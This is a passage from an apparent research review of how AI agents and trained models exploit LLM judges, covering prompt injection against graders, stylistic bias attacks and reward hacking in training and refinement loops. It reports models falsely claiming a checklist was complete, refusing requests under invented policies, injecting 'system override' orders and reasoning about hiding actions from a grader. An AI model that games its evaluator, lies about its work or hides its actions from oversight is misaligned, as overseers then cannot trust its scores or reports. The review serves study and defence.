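In the second pair, for example, "{" spread first because the model wrote it more often. Once most answers were "{", the judge accepted about 69% of all answers, so "{" no longer did better than average. "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time, still did. Propensity mattered most at the start, and the false-positive rate mattered more later. But a higher false-positive rate helps a pattern only if the model is still writing it by then. In one of the four runs, the model had stopped writing the pattern with the higher rate, so the first exploit stayed in place.

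Blocking the pattern that had originally won didn't help for long either. In two repeated runs with that pattern blocked, another took off only 10 training steps later than the original had in one run and 20 in the other.

### Exploits that nobody planted

The experiment's main limit is that the researchers supplied the exploits, so it can show which of several available exploits wins but not what an agent would come up with by itself. Without planted patterns, the model exploited nothing in 300 steps. Even if a judge had accepted every natural example, there would have been fewer than 0.03 accepted answers per step, about 70 times less than the exposure of any pattern that a model exploited first. The experiment also used a single small model, and its judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on maths answers. By contrast, a judge that scores essays from 1 to 10 can reward padding a little without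 accepting an empty answer.

Other training runs have produced exploits without any planting. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small judge to train models to continue human conversations. The models learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details needlessly, ask unnecessary questions, offer several alternative replies in parentheses and repeat recent turns word for word. When the researchers filtered out some of these and added a reward based on length, other exploits appeared. Chat models already tend to be wordy and agreeable, so these exploits fit the exposure account, although the study doesn't report how common they were before training.

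Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a more detailed case, which she found by accident. She was training each of four models on four mixes of data, for 16 runs, and GPT-4o graded the factual answers against the correct ones. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. After about 400 steps, its pass rate on SimpleQA, a set of questions it had never trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

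The model hadn't learned the answers. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o passed 31.3% of its answers, but only 6.7% of them contained the correct one. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of 95%. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, the pass rate stayed between 32% and 34%.

The format had changed. Headings appeared in 59% of the model's HotpotQA answers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. An invented section titled "Key context" appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13% elsewhere.

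To test whether format was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing the answer itself. The pass rate of the original, untrained Qwen3-4B on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. GPT-4o may well prefer structured answers, but these figures could overstate the effect because the reformatting model might have added correct facts despite its instructions. Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the right answer.

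A model could find this style partly because headings were common in the other runs, which gave training plenty of examples to reward. GPT-4o also accepted only 24% of the untrained model's HotpotQA answers, close to the acceptance rate on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, so an accepted exploit would have had a large advantage.

It is harder to explain why only one run found it. Three other models trained on HotpotQA alone with the same judge, and none adopted the style. The difference could come from how often each model used the style at the start, or from luck. Su has since switched to a much shorter judge prompt and hasn't seen the problem again in many further runs. If each run had a one-in-16 chance of finding the exploit, luck would be an unlikely explanation for its absence only after about 46 clean runs, and she doesn't say how many she did.

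### Training, selection and prompt revision

Training makes a rewarded pattern more common by changing the weights, but best-of-n selection and prompt optimisers can favour it too. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest judge score. Wahi compares the three methods and concludes that they have no general ranking by risk, because it depends on whether a method can reach the outputs the judge overrates.

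The comparison involves no new experiments with language models. It relies on published results and a calculation with five possible outputs. The best output has a true quality of 0.9 and a judge score of 0.8, and the model produces it 16% of the time. The rarest output has a true quality of only 0.1, but the judge gives it a perfect 1.0. The model produces it 0.5% of the time. Wahi's numbers give these results for best-of-n selection:

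| Answers per question | Chance of keeping the rarest output | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39.4% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Selecting from eight answers more than doubles the true quality, but selecting from 1,000 almost always picks the output that the judge overrates most. So an exploit's rarity protects the judge only while the number of attempts is small.

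Wahi also includes a simplified stand-in for prompt revision that can only shift the probabilities along one fixed direction. With the same judge, this method ends at a quality of 0.60, because it can't put all the probability on the rare output. But if the judge's largest error is on the most common output, quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. Restricting an optimiser to small changes doesn't help much when the judge overrates something the model already does.

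Real prompts can also change behaviour more abruptly than this stand-in. One sentence in a prompt can turn a rare pattern into a standard part of every answer, as the stock preamble did in the contract case. Whether a prompt optimiser finds a weakness therefore probably depends on how often it proposes such a sentence, not on how often the agent would have used the pattern without one.

Results from individual tasks are also a poor basis for a ranking. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes than methods that don't update the model's weights. Its widely cited 25-fold gap comes from one example about social-media engagement, as Wahi points out.

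### What critiques do to propensity

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure only in weight training, so applying it to refinement loops is an inference. In a refinement loop, an exploit has to persist in the text itself. If a judge rewards a padded paragraph, the paragraph usually stays in the next draft. One success may therefore be enough for the exploit to persist, whereas the patterns in the training experiment needed hundreds.

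Written critiques can also make an agent more likely to do whatever the judge mentions. An agent that pads 30% of its revisions might pad 90% of them after the judge asks for more detail. At the invented false-positive rate of 20%, the chance that the judge rewards padding at least once in five revisions would rise from 27% to 63%.

Judges' critiques often include requests for more detail, clearer structure or closer attention to the rubric. These requests make the agent more likely to add length, polish and rubric vocabulary. Because the requests are often good advice, the resulting exploits are hard to distinguish from real improvements. There is no reason for a critique to include a request for instructions addressed to the judge, so critiques barely change how likely the agent is to try prompt injection. They also can't help an agent that doesn't control the order of the answers exploit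 position bias.

The college essay experiment fits this account, since the author kept adding what the judge's feedback called for. The contract case fits less well, because the record of earlier edits contained nothing to point the optimiser towards the terms the judge scored highly. A model trained on contract language may use those terms often enough without prompting.

The result for hard problems may carry over too. An exploit gains an agent little when it can meet the request honestly, but when it can't, honest revisions stop raising the score and an exploit that still raises it is easier to notice. That may be why GPT-4 invented a friend for a college essay and the paper-revising models invented results.

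None of the refinement studies described so far measured both parts of exposure. Hatzel and colleagues counted which kinds of edit a model chose, and Soumik measured how judges respond to padding and formatting, but they used different models and texts. A proper test would record how often an agent makes each kind of edit before it receives any feedback, measure how much that edit changes the judge's score when quality stays the same, and check whether the product of the two predicts which weaknesses the agent exploits.

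### Do agents ever address their grader unasked?

We found no published case in which an agent told only to improve a text inserted an instruction to its judge. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) contains the closest case without weight training. It describes experiments with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score.

In one experiment, the program had to solve a logic puzzle with three doors and three guards. One guard always lied, one always told the truth, and one was truthful only about a particular door. The program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and the best prize was $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

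AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee $110 if the guards followed the rules. But the questions were too convoluted for the cheap models to answer reliably, and the program won only $83 on average. Simpler wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed what it called "prompt injection," although nobody had suggested it. The final version of the program announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth, and it won $110 every time.

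The score rose, but the solution to the puzzle got worse. The final question would have failed if the guard had ignored the order and kept lying, while the original questions would still have worked. This fits the account of hard problems, since the injection appeared only after honest rewording had stalled.

However, the guards weren't grading anything, although their replies determined the score. The program's job was also to write messages to language models, so AlphaEvolve only had to change what those messages said. An agent editing an essay would have to start writing to a reader its task never mentions, which is probably much less common.

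A second case does involve a judge, but it comes from training a model's weights. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a judge that reasons before it gives a score. The model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that each request supposedly broke, and add an assessment that its refusal was appropriate. On a creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the default judge, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

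The assessment at the end doesn't help the user, so it is best understood as text for the judge. It works more like a code comment declaring the program correct than like an order. Earlier models in the project had also tended to write outputs aimed at high scores, so Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to the judge's prompt, but the exploit still developed. Chat models already write refusals, and the judge's instructions mention harmlessness, so the model's tendency to refuse and the judge's tendency to accept refusals may both have been fairly high from the start.

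There is also evidence that a model can think about its grader without writing to it. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was reasoning internally about how a grader would score its work. In one, it was considering how to hide certain actions from the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in its written scratchpad, and the quoted passage doesn't describe any message to the grader.

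The lack of recorded cases in refinement loops is weak evidence that agents there don't write orders to the judge. Pan and colleagues' essay experiment produced 920 revisions across both models. Even if someone had read them all and found no such orders, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, 30 times the rate in the invented example. The rate is probably higher for agents whose work includes writing instructions for other models, as AlphaEvolve's did.

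## How quickly are weaknesses found, compared with deliberate attacks?

An agent that finds exploits purely by chance needs many attempts to find a rare one. If it produces the exploit in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of finding it within n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears with probability p on each attempt, an agent needs about 3/p independent attempts, or 30,000 if the exploit appears once in 10,000. But attempts in a refinement loop aren't independent. The agent sees how its last attempt scored and can work out what to change, so it may find a rare exploit much sooner.

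### Reflecting on low rewards

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four OpenAI models. A model attempted a task and saw its reward. If the reward was too low, the researchers prompted the model to reflect on how it could improve, and it tried again while able to see its earlier attempts and reflections. This series of attempts, called a rollout, ended when the model earned a high reward or ran out of attempts.

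In the main task, a user asks the model to check that everything on a list has been done before an expensive training run. Some items, which were the model's responsibility, have not been done, and it is too late to do them. The model earns a high reward only if it claims the list is complete.

Without reflection, GPT-4o mini never made this false claim in 10,240 attempts, while GPT-4o made it in 0.2% of attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. With reflection, GPT-4o mini made it in 2% of its 512 rollouts, and the other models did so in up to 97% of theirs. The more capable models also tended to make the claim after fewer attempts.

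In a wider test on several tasks, McKee-Reid and colleagues allowed ten attempts per rollout in one set and five in another. If GPT-4o mini also had ten attempts per rollout on the checklist, the extra attempts alone can't explain why it found the cheat in 2% of rollouts. It never found the cheat in 10,240 attempts without reflection, so the true rate per attempt is probably below 0.03%, and ten independent attempts would find it in at most 0.3% of rollouts. Reflection would then have made finding it at least about seven times as likely.

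However, this speed doesn't directly show how quickly models find a judge's biases. The model could win only by cheating, so every honest attempt failed and pushed it to try something else. A fixed rule set the reward for the checklist, so there was no judge with a bias toward headings or long answers. One of the other tasks used a language model as the grader, but that grader was instructed to reward agreement with the user, so a model that agreed wasn't exploiting a mistake.

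The models also had unusually strong hints, because their instructions said that they were being trained by reinforcement learning and which folder held the training code. Not every success was a deliberate lie, since some models tried to finish the missing items even though the instructions said it was too late. No model learned through reflection alone to edit the code that calculated its own reward, which was the most extreme cheat available.

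### Shortcuts that an agent can ignore

More recent agents often cheat even when they could make progress honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave tables of data to seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked them to build a program that makes predictions. Each agent could edit its program and check the score repeatedly until time ran out.

Two of the three tasks contained both a real pattern to learn and a shortcut. In one, the same people or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer. In the other, public test cases had near-copies in the training data. A hidden test had neither kind of overlap, so a program that relied on the shortcut did badly on it.

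Agents exploited the overlapping entities in 82.5% of runs and the near-copies in 72.5%. In the third task, as with the checklist, honest work could not raise the score, because the labels were random. Yet only 16.3% of runs on this task counted as cheating. The criteria were fairly lenient, since an agent could read the forbidden test labels without being counted as a cheat if its final program didn't depend on them.

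Most of the agents that cheated had noticed the problem. For six of the seven agents, a remark naming the shortcut or questioning the method appeared in at least 88% of the runs that two LLM judges both classified as cheating. An agent that recognises a shortcut can use it without waiting for a draft that exploits it by chance.

*COBALT* (2026) also reports considerable in-context reward hacking by recent models when some of the tests that check their code are wrong. But the agents in both studies were trying to pass tests. The best available evidence on how quickly an undirected agent benefits from an LLM judge's preferences comes from the comparison conditions in an attack experiment.

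### Half the gain from one plain rewrite

In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) built an attack called BITE around eight stylistic edits that earlier research had found to sway judges, including adding length, changing the tone, adding formatting and inventing a citation. BITE has 25 tries per answer and learns which edits work on a judge from its scores alone. Its reported success rates are above 65%, with score gains of one to two points on a nine-point scale.

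They also tried three simpler methods. In the first, a model rewrote the answer once for fluency and clarity. In the second, it made 25 such rewrites, working from a pool of the three highest-scoring versions so far. The third applied BITE's eight edits in random order, also with 25 tries. The table shows the average gain across five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini, on questions from two chatbot benchmarks.

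| Method | AlpacaEval, factual | AlpacaEval, open-ended | Arena-Hard, factual | Arena-Hard, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain rewrite | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| 25 plain rewrites | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| 25 random edits from the list | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| BITE | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

A single plain rewrite gained 48% to 57% as much as BITE, even though the rewriting model had no list of biases and no feedback from the judge. Random edits gained 96% to 98% as much as BITE. Knowing which biases judges tend to have therefore contributed far more to the gain than learning a particular judge's preferences.

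The gap was wider when the judge compared the edited answer with another model's answer. One plain rewrite changed the verdict to favour the edited answer in 28% to 54% of cases, while BITE did so in 65% to 79%.

Plain rewriting is the closest of these methods to an agent trying to improve its work, but its gain is not all judge error. Rewriting for clarity may well have made some answers clearer, and no people rated the answers. The figures in the first row are therefore best read as an upper limit on what one undirected rewrite gained from these judges' mistakes. An agent that also reads the judge's critiques could gain more.

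Luck affects the other three rows because they count the highest score an answer received over 25 tries, much as Xu and colleagues' translation loop does. Yang, Hooi and colleagues don't report a control in which the judge scores the unedited answer 25 times. But all three methods benefit from this luck, so it doesn't easily explain why the known edits did so much better than repeated rewriting.

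### Did the edits keep the meaning?

BITE is meant to change only the style. GPT-5 compared answers before and after each kind of edit on a scale from −1 to 1. It scored added length at 1.000 and markdown at 0.991, but the invented citation at only 0.717. A made-up source is a false statement, so at least that edit changes more than style. Another edit adds irrelevant information, yet GPT-5 scored it at 0.950.

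Repeated plain rewriting, with no intent to exploit the judge, may have changed the content more than the BITE attack, which makes small, targeted edits. On Arena-Hard, an automatic measure of similarity between the first and last versions averaged 0.797 for 25 plain rewrites and 0.906 for BITE. This measure doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

Yang, Hooi and colleagues also tried the methods on AI reviews of research papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score rose from 5.28 to 6.59 with repeated plain rewriting and to 7.44 with BITE. o3-mini's average rose from 7.43 to 7.53 with plain rewriting and to 7.67 with BITE. Across the five judges, plain rewriting produced 42% to 73% of BITE's gain. These figures need some caution because the description of the test doesn't make clear whether the methods edited the papers or the reviews.

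BITE's gains mostly didn't carry over to other judges. All five judges seemed to favour longer answers, but they differed on other features. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewarded special characters, while o3-mini penalised them. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest to fool with answers tuned for another judge.

More access to a judge doesn't guarantee a faster attack. An earlier method, JudgeDeceiver, uses the judge's weights to search for text that raises the score. On Llama 3 8B, it gained nothing after 25 steps and 1.00 points after 600, while BITE gained 1.48 points after 25 tries. On a small judge that reasons before it answers, JudgeDeceiver gained nothing even after 600 steps, and black-box search through ordinary style changes was faster and more effective.

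### A constant answer that beat real chatbots

The largest gains come from a deliberate attack with a much larger budget. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model," a program that gives the same answer to every question. The answer contains nothing useful, so it should lose every comparison.

The first attempt used ChatGPT to write dozens of persuasive responses, each to be submitted unchanged for every question. They contained things like claims to be accurate and complete, but did not answer the question. With a late-2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, these responses won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

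A prompt injection based on knowledge of the benchmark's grading prompt did much better, with a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. An automated search raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot. The answers from the search also scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, level with the best verified chatbot, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best chatbot scored 8.96.

The attackers could query the judge and use the probabilities behind its verdicts, but they never saw the benchmark questions. They searched on a few public questions instead, running 384 steps on ten questions for AlpacaEval and 64 steps on four for MT-Bench. If each step used every question once, the searches took 3,840 and 256 judge calls. The gains carried over to the benchmarks' own questions, but the three headline results all involved the same judge.

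AlpacaEval's length correction raised the constant answer's win rate by almost ten points, from 76.9%, because the answer was short. A correction for one bias can thus give an attacker something new to exploit. No account of how the benchmarks responded has turned up, and the 2024 answer may not still work on current judges.

### One attempt against an automatic grader

Students usually have far less access, since they submit an exam answer once and see only the final mark. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks under these conditions, using 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions. The same added text had to work for every question, and the attacker didn't know the questions, the rubric or the model behind the grader.

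Three kinds of attack on five graders raised the mark 56.9% of the time on average. A hand-written injection raised every mark that Llama 3.1 8B gave, but it succeeded less than 10% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on some questions it lowered Claude's average mark. A longer attack succeeded more often on Claude, between 20% and 72% of the time depending on which of the four sets of questions was used.

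These success rates somewhat overstate how well the attacks worked, because any increase in score counted as a success and a grader can score the same answer higher the second time. For example, one attack against GPT-5-mini succeeded 28.8% of the time on one set of questions, although the average increase in score was not statistically significant.

An attack that a model refined using scores was weaker and less consistent than the hand-written injections. The model wrote the attack, saw how much it changed the marks on practice answers, and tried to improve it over several rounds. Li, Filippov and colleagues suggest that an attacker can't tell from a score why an attempt failed.

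In the checklist experiment, by contrast, a low reward was enough, but the model could read the checklist and had few options, so it could easily guess what would raise the reward. In an open-ended task, an agent would probably need either a good critique or prior knowledge of the judge's biases. This is consistent with BITE's results, where the list of biases accounted for most of the advantage over plain rewriting.

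### Abstracts written for an AI reviewer

An attacker who can try enough versions has less need for a critique. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rewrote only the abstracts of research papers. An abstract makes up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. The main results cover 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI.

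A model wrote four new abstracts in each of five rounds, and the best one became the starting point for the next. The method calls for six AI reviews of each abstract, or 120 in total, although a figure caption gives half that number. Optimising an abstract took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of rewriting: rewording without changing the meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the claims. The best of the three raised the rating significantly for about 38% of papers. Those papers' ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. More than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected got a significantly higher rating.

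These gains are more reliable than the best scores recorded during the search. The researchers collected eight new reviews of each final abstract, so earlier lucky reviews didn't count towards the result. Counting the best of three strategies could still inflate the success rate. If a paper counted as a success whenever any of the three passed the significance test, up to about 14% of papers could succeed by chance alone.

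The rewritten abstracts also raised the reviewers' ratings of the research itself. Scores for soundness and contribution went up more than scores for presentation, although the experiments hadn't changed. The abstracts didn't become more fluent by an automatic measure, and those written from a summary were slightly less fluent than the originals. But a rewrite can make a paper's importance clearer without making the abstract more fluent. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that the changes don't affect merit, and they didn't have people rate the papers before and after.

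Unlike BITE's edits, many of these abstracts also worked on other reviewers. Changing the model or the review instructions usually lowered the success rate, but the gains in successful cases stayed similar in size. The scores of longer papers were harder to inflate. Among 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*, rewriting succeeded for four with Gemini 3 Flash and one with GPT-5.4 Mini.

An attack that fails at first can succeed with a bigger budget. On one paper, the ordinary attack hadn't produced a significant gain, but about 17 times the budget raised the rating by roughly another point. Because this was a single, chosen paper, the result doesn't show how much extra budget usually helps.

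The deliberate search may not have gained much more than ordinary editing. If the unsuccessful abstracts gained nothing, the average gain over all papers was about 0.3 to 0.5 points. In Baumann and colleagues' study, a single rewrite of the whole paper gained 0.45 points. However, the attackers changed far less text, and the two studies used different papers and reviewers.

### The results together

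The table gives pointwise scores for the four methods that Yang, Hooi and colleagues compared. "Judge calls" are those the agent or attacker could use to choose or improve the text, excluding calls that only measured the final result.

| Experiment | What the agent or attacker knew | Judge calls | Gain | Was the content preserved? | Did it carry over to other judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on low rewards (McKee-Reid and colleagues) | Its rewards and earlier attempts | Up to 10 attempts in the wider test | Cheat found in 2% to 97% of rollouts | No, the report was false | Doesn't apply, since a fixed rule set the reward |
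| One plain rewrite (Yang, Hooi and colleagues) | Nothing about the judge | 0 | 0.90–2.17 points on a 9-point scale | Mostly, by automatic similarity | Not reported |
| 25 plain rewrites (Yang, Hooi and colleagues) | Which versions scored highest | 25 | 1.09–3.02 points | Less so on Arena-Hard | Not reported |
| Random edits (Yang, Hooi and colleagues) | A list of common biases | 25 | 1.81–3.70 points | Mostly, but some edits add false claims | Not reported |
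| BITE (Yang, Hooi and colleagues) | The same list and the effect of each edit | 25 | 1.85–3.82 points | Mostly, but some edits add false claims | Mostly not |
| Null model with search (Zheng, Pang and colleagues) | The grading prompt and verdict probabilities | Roughly 256–3,840 | 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval | There was no useful content | Carried over to new questions; same judge |
| Attacks on exam graders (Li, Filippov and colleagues) | Nothing about the question or grader | 0 for the hand-written attack | Higher marks in 56.9% of cases, across all three attacks | Yes, but with text added | Yes, with large differences |
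| Rewritten abstracts (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | The AI reviewer's ratings | About 120 per strategy | Significant rise for 38% of papers, by 0.88–1.31 out of 10 | Depends on the strategy | Yes, but less often |

The table doesn't show how much faster an attacker is, because its success rates measure different outcomes: a false claim, any rise in the mark, or a statistically significant increase. It is also easier to raise a score by one point from 5 than from 8. In the paper-review test, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's scores started at 7.90 on a nine-point scale, so no method could raise them by much more than a point.

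The number of judge calls doesn't account for what the attacker knew beforehand. BITE uses only 25 calls, but its list of edits comes from years of research on biased judges. An agent without the list might need many more calls to discover the same preferences. But current models may have been trained on that research, so an agent could start with some of the same knowledge.

The methods can also produce different kinds of text. Wahi distinguishes what a method could produce from what a search finds. A plain rewriter could write a command to the judge but is very unlikely to try it, while an attacker starts with one. Even if both gain a point, they may not be equally good at finding weaknesses.

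The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of independent quality ratings. Human raters showed that scores were inflated in the college essay experiment, but none of the attack studies in the table had people rate quality before and after the attack. The gains in those studies may therefore combine real improvement, judge error and luck in different proportions.

### Changing only the instruction

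A fair comparison would use the same model, starting drafts, judge and number of judge calls for every run, and change only the instruction. One group of agents would be told only to improve the work, another to raise the judge's score without improving the work, and a third simply to get a higher score. The third group would show whether mentioning the score is enough to change an agent's behaviour.

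Each group would need the same feedback and history. If the attackers saw only scores while the ordinary agents also read critiques, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the feedback. A further group could receive a list of known biases, since BITE's results suggest that such a list makes a large difference.

People who don't know which instruction an agent had would rate the starting and final drafts. With judge scores S and human scores Q on the same scale, the gain from judge error is:

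G = ΔS − ΔQ

Suppose the judge's scores rise by 2 points in both groups, while human scores rise by 1.5 in the "improve" group and stay the same in the attack group. Then G is 0.5 for the ordinary agents and 2 for the attackers, so the ordinary agents would have gained a quarter as much from the judge's errors.

To measure speed, the researchers would save every draft and have fresh copies of the judge score it several times. They could then count the calls before G passes a set threshold and stays there for two checks in a row, much as Lyu and colleagues did in training. Some runs would never reach the threshold, and leaving them out would make the ordinary agents look faster than they are. The analysis would therefore have to include them as runs without an exploit.

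The experiment would also need a control in which the judge repeatedly scores the same unedited drafts, to show how much of the gain is luck. Rescoring the drafts with a judge from another model family could show whether the gains carry over. Finding rare exploits would require many runs. If an exploit appears in only 1% of loops, the experiment would need about 300 loops for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

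Two studies use parts of this design. Baumann and colleagues tried ordinary and jailbreak prompts on the same papers and reviewers, but even the ordinary prompts asked for a higher score, and each paper had only one rewrite.

Prasad and colleagues varied the instructions given to agents working in a loop. Agents told only to raise the test score cheated in 60.2% of runs, compared with 54.0% when a rule also warned against invalid shortcuts. The rule reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. A similar experiment with an LLM judge would need one instruction to attack the judge and another to improve the work, with human ratings in place of the hidden test.

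## Do stronger models and better judges reduce the problem?

A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes, which leaves an agent less to exploit, but a stronger agent should be better at finding the mistakes that remain. In the earlier invented example, the judge wrongly rewarded padding in 6% of an agent's drafts. If a better judge wrongly rewards 5% of padded drafts instead of 20%, that figure falls to 1.5%. If a better agent then learns that the judge rewards padding, and pads 90% of its drafts instead of 30%, the figure rises to 4.5%.

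Replacing both models at once would make the judge four times harder to fool, but the agent would pad three times as often, so the figure would fall from 6% to 4.5%. Someone who saw only that fall might conclude that stronger models are slightly safer.

In the college essay experiment, Pan, He and colleagues changed both the author and the judge from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so either change could explain the smaller gap. Alexander's study separates the two but has no human ratings. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that more capable agents tended to cheat sooner, but their experiment did not use an LLM judge. None of these experiments both compares weaker and stronger agents against the same LLM judge and has people rate the results.

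### A better judge can keep an old bias

There is more evidence on judges, and it is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had far less position bias than the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash in Norman and colleagues' tests, but in Soumik's tests it favoured markdown slightly more than Flash did.

Resistance to injected orders improves more clearly in stronger judges. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, these orders worked about twice as often on the weakest judge as on the strongest. A better judge may therefore lose the crudest errors first and keep its bias toward headings. That would do little about an agent that only revises its text, because such an agent rarely writes orders to the judge. High accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that a judge is harder to exploit either. The model that Lyu and colleagues trained exploited the more accurate of two related judges in more runs.

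### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit when a model optimises against them. The optimisation involved training the model's weights, so their results don't apply directly to refinement loops.

The "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its scores from about 164,000 examples. Some small judges gave only a score. Others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

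Liu and colleagues then trained three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) to get high scores from these small judges. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b graded the models' answers to 1,000 separate prompts. The small judge's score served as S, the number the training raised, and gpt-oss-120b's score stood in for Q, the independent quality.

Most of the models trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent the fall.

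With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores kept rising. The table compares some of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b and 0 means no more than chance.

| Judge used in training | Reasoning before the score | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
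| Qwen3-14B with a rubric for each prompt | None | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| Qwen3-8B | Short, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Fell by the end |
| Qwen3-8B | Medium, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Higher than with short reasoning, lower than with long |
| Qwen3-8B | Long, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-4B | Long | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, without imitating gpt-oss-120b | Its own | 86.0 | Fell by the end |

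A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers poorly predicted what happened in training against that judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed slightly more than any of the reasoning judges, but training against it still failed. The small reasoning judge agreed less, yet the scores kept rising in training against it.

### What the rising scores concealed

The answers behind those scores were often useless. The trained Llama model had learned the self-praising refusals described earlier. For example, when a user asked for an essay on habits to change to become successful, the model refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays. gpt-oss-120b treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the Llama model's outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout. They then rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target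 this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

So the reasoning judges didn't stop the exploitation, at least for the Llama model. They led to an exploit that also fooled the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. This may be worse for a developer, because checking the model with gpt-oss-120b would have shown steady progress, whereas the same check would have revealed the exploitation of a non-reasoning judge.

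One likely reason is that the small reasoning judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b and picked up its weaknesses, so an answer that fooled them would also fool gpt-oss-120b. This fits the last row of the table, where the judge reasoned without having imitated gpt-oss-120b and the exploits didn't transfer. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they present access to the stronger judge's reasoning as essential to a good judge.

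Shared blind spots can't be the only explanation, because the Llama model also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The first column of scores is for the model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge above, and the second is for one trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers.

| Arena-Hard-V2 prompts | Llama, pointwise judge | Llama, pairwise judge | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
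|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 89.6% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Hard prompts | 39.1% | 86.2% | 86.8% | 48.5% |

The pairwise version instead added requirements that the user had never set and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's wishes and marked the other answer down for ignoring them. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so they may share some weaknesses.

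An agent evidently doesn't have to be stronger than its judge to fool it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, deceived two much stronger models. The other two trained models did worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. Results from three models of similar size can't show whether greater strength would have helped.

The Llama model did have a very large number of attempts. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the models had found a strategy that worked. With a batch size of 1,024, 700 steps means at least 700,000 graded answers, far more than a refinement loop of five or 25 drafts provides. But a stronger agent might need far fewer attempts if it can work out what its grader rewards.

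### Models that reason about their grader

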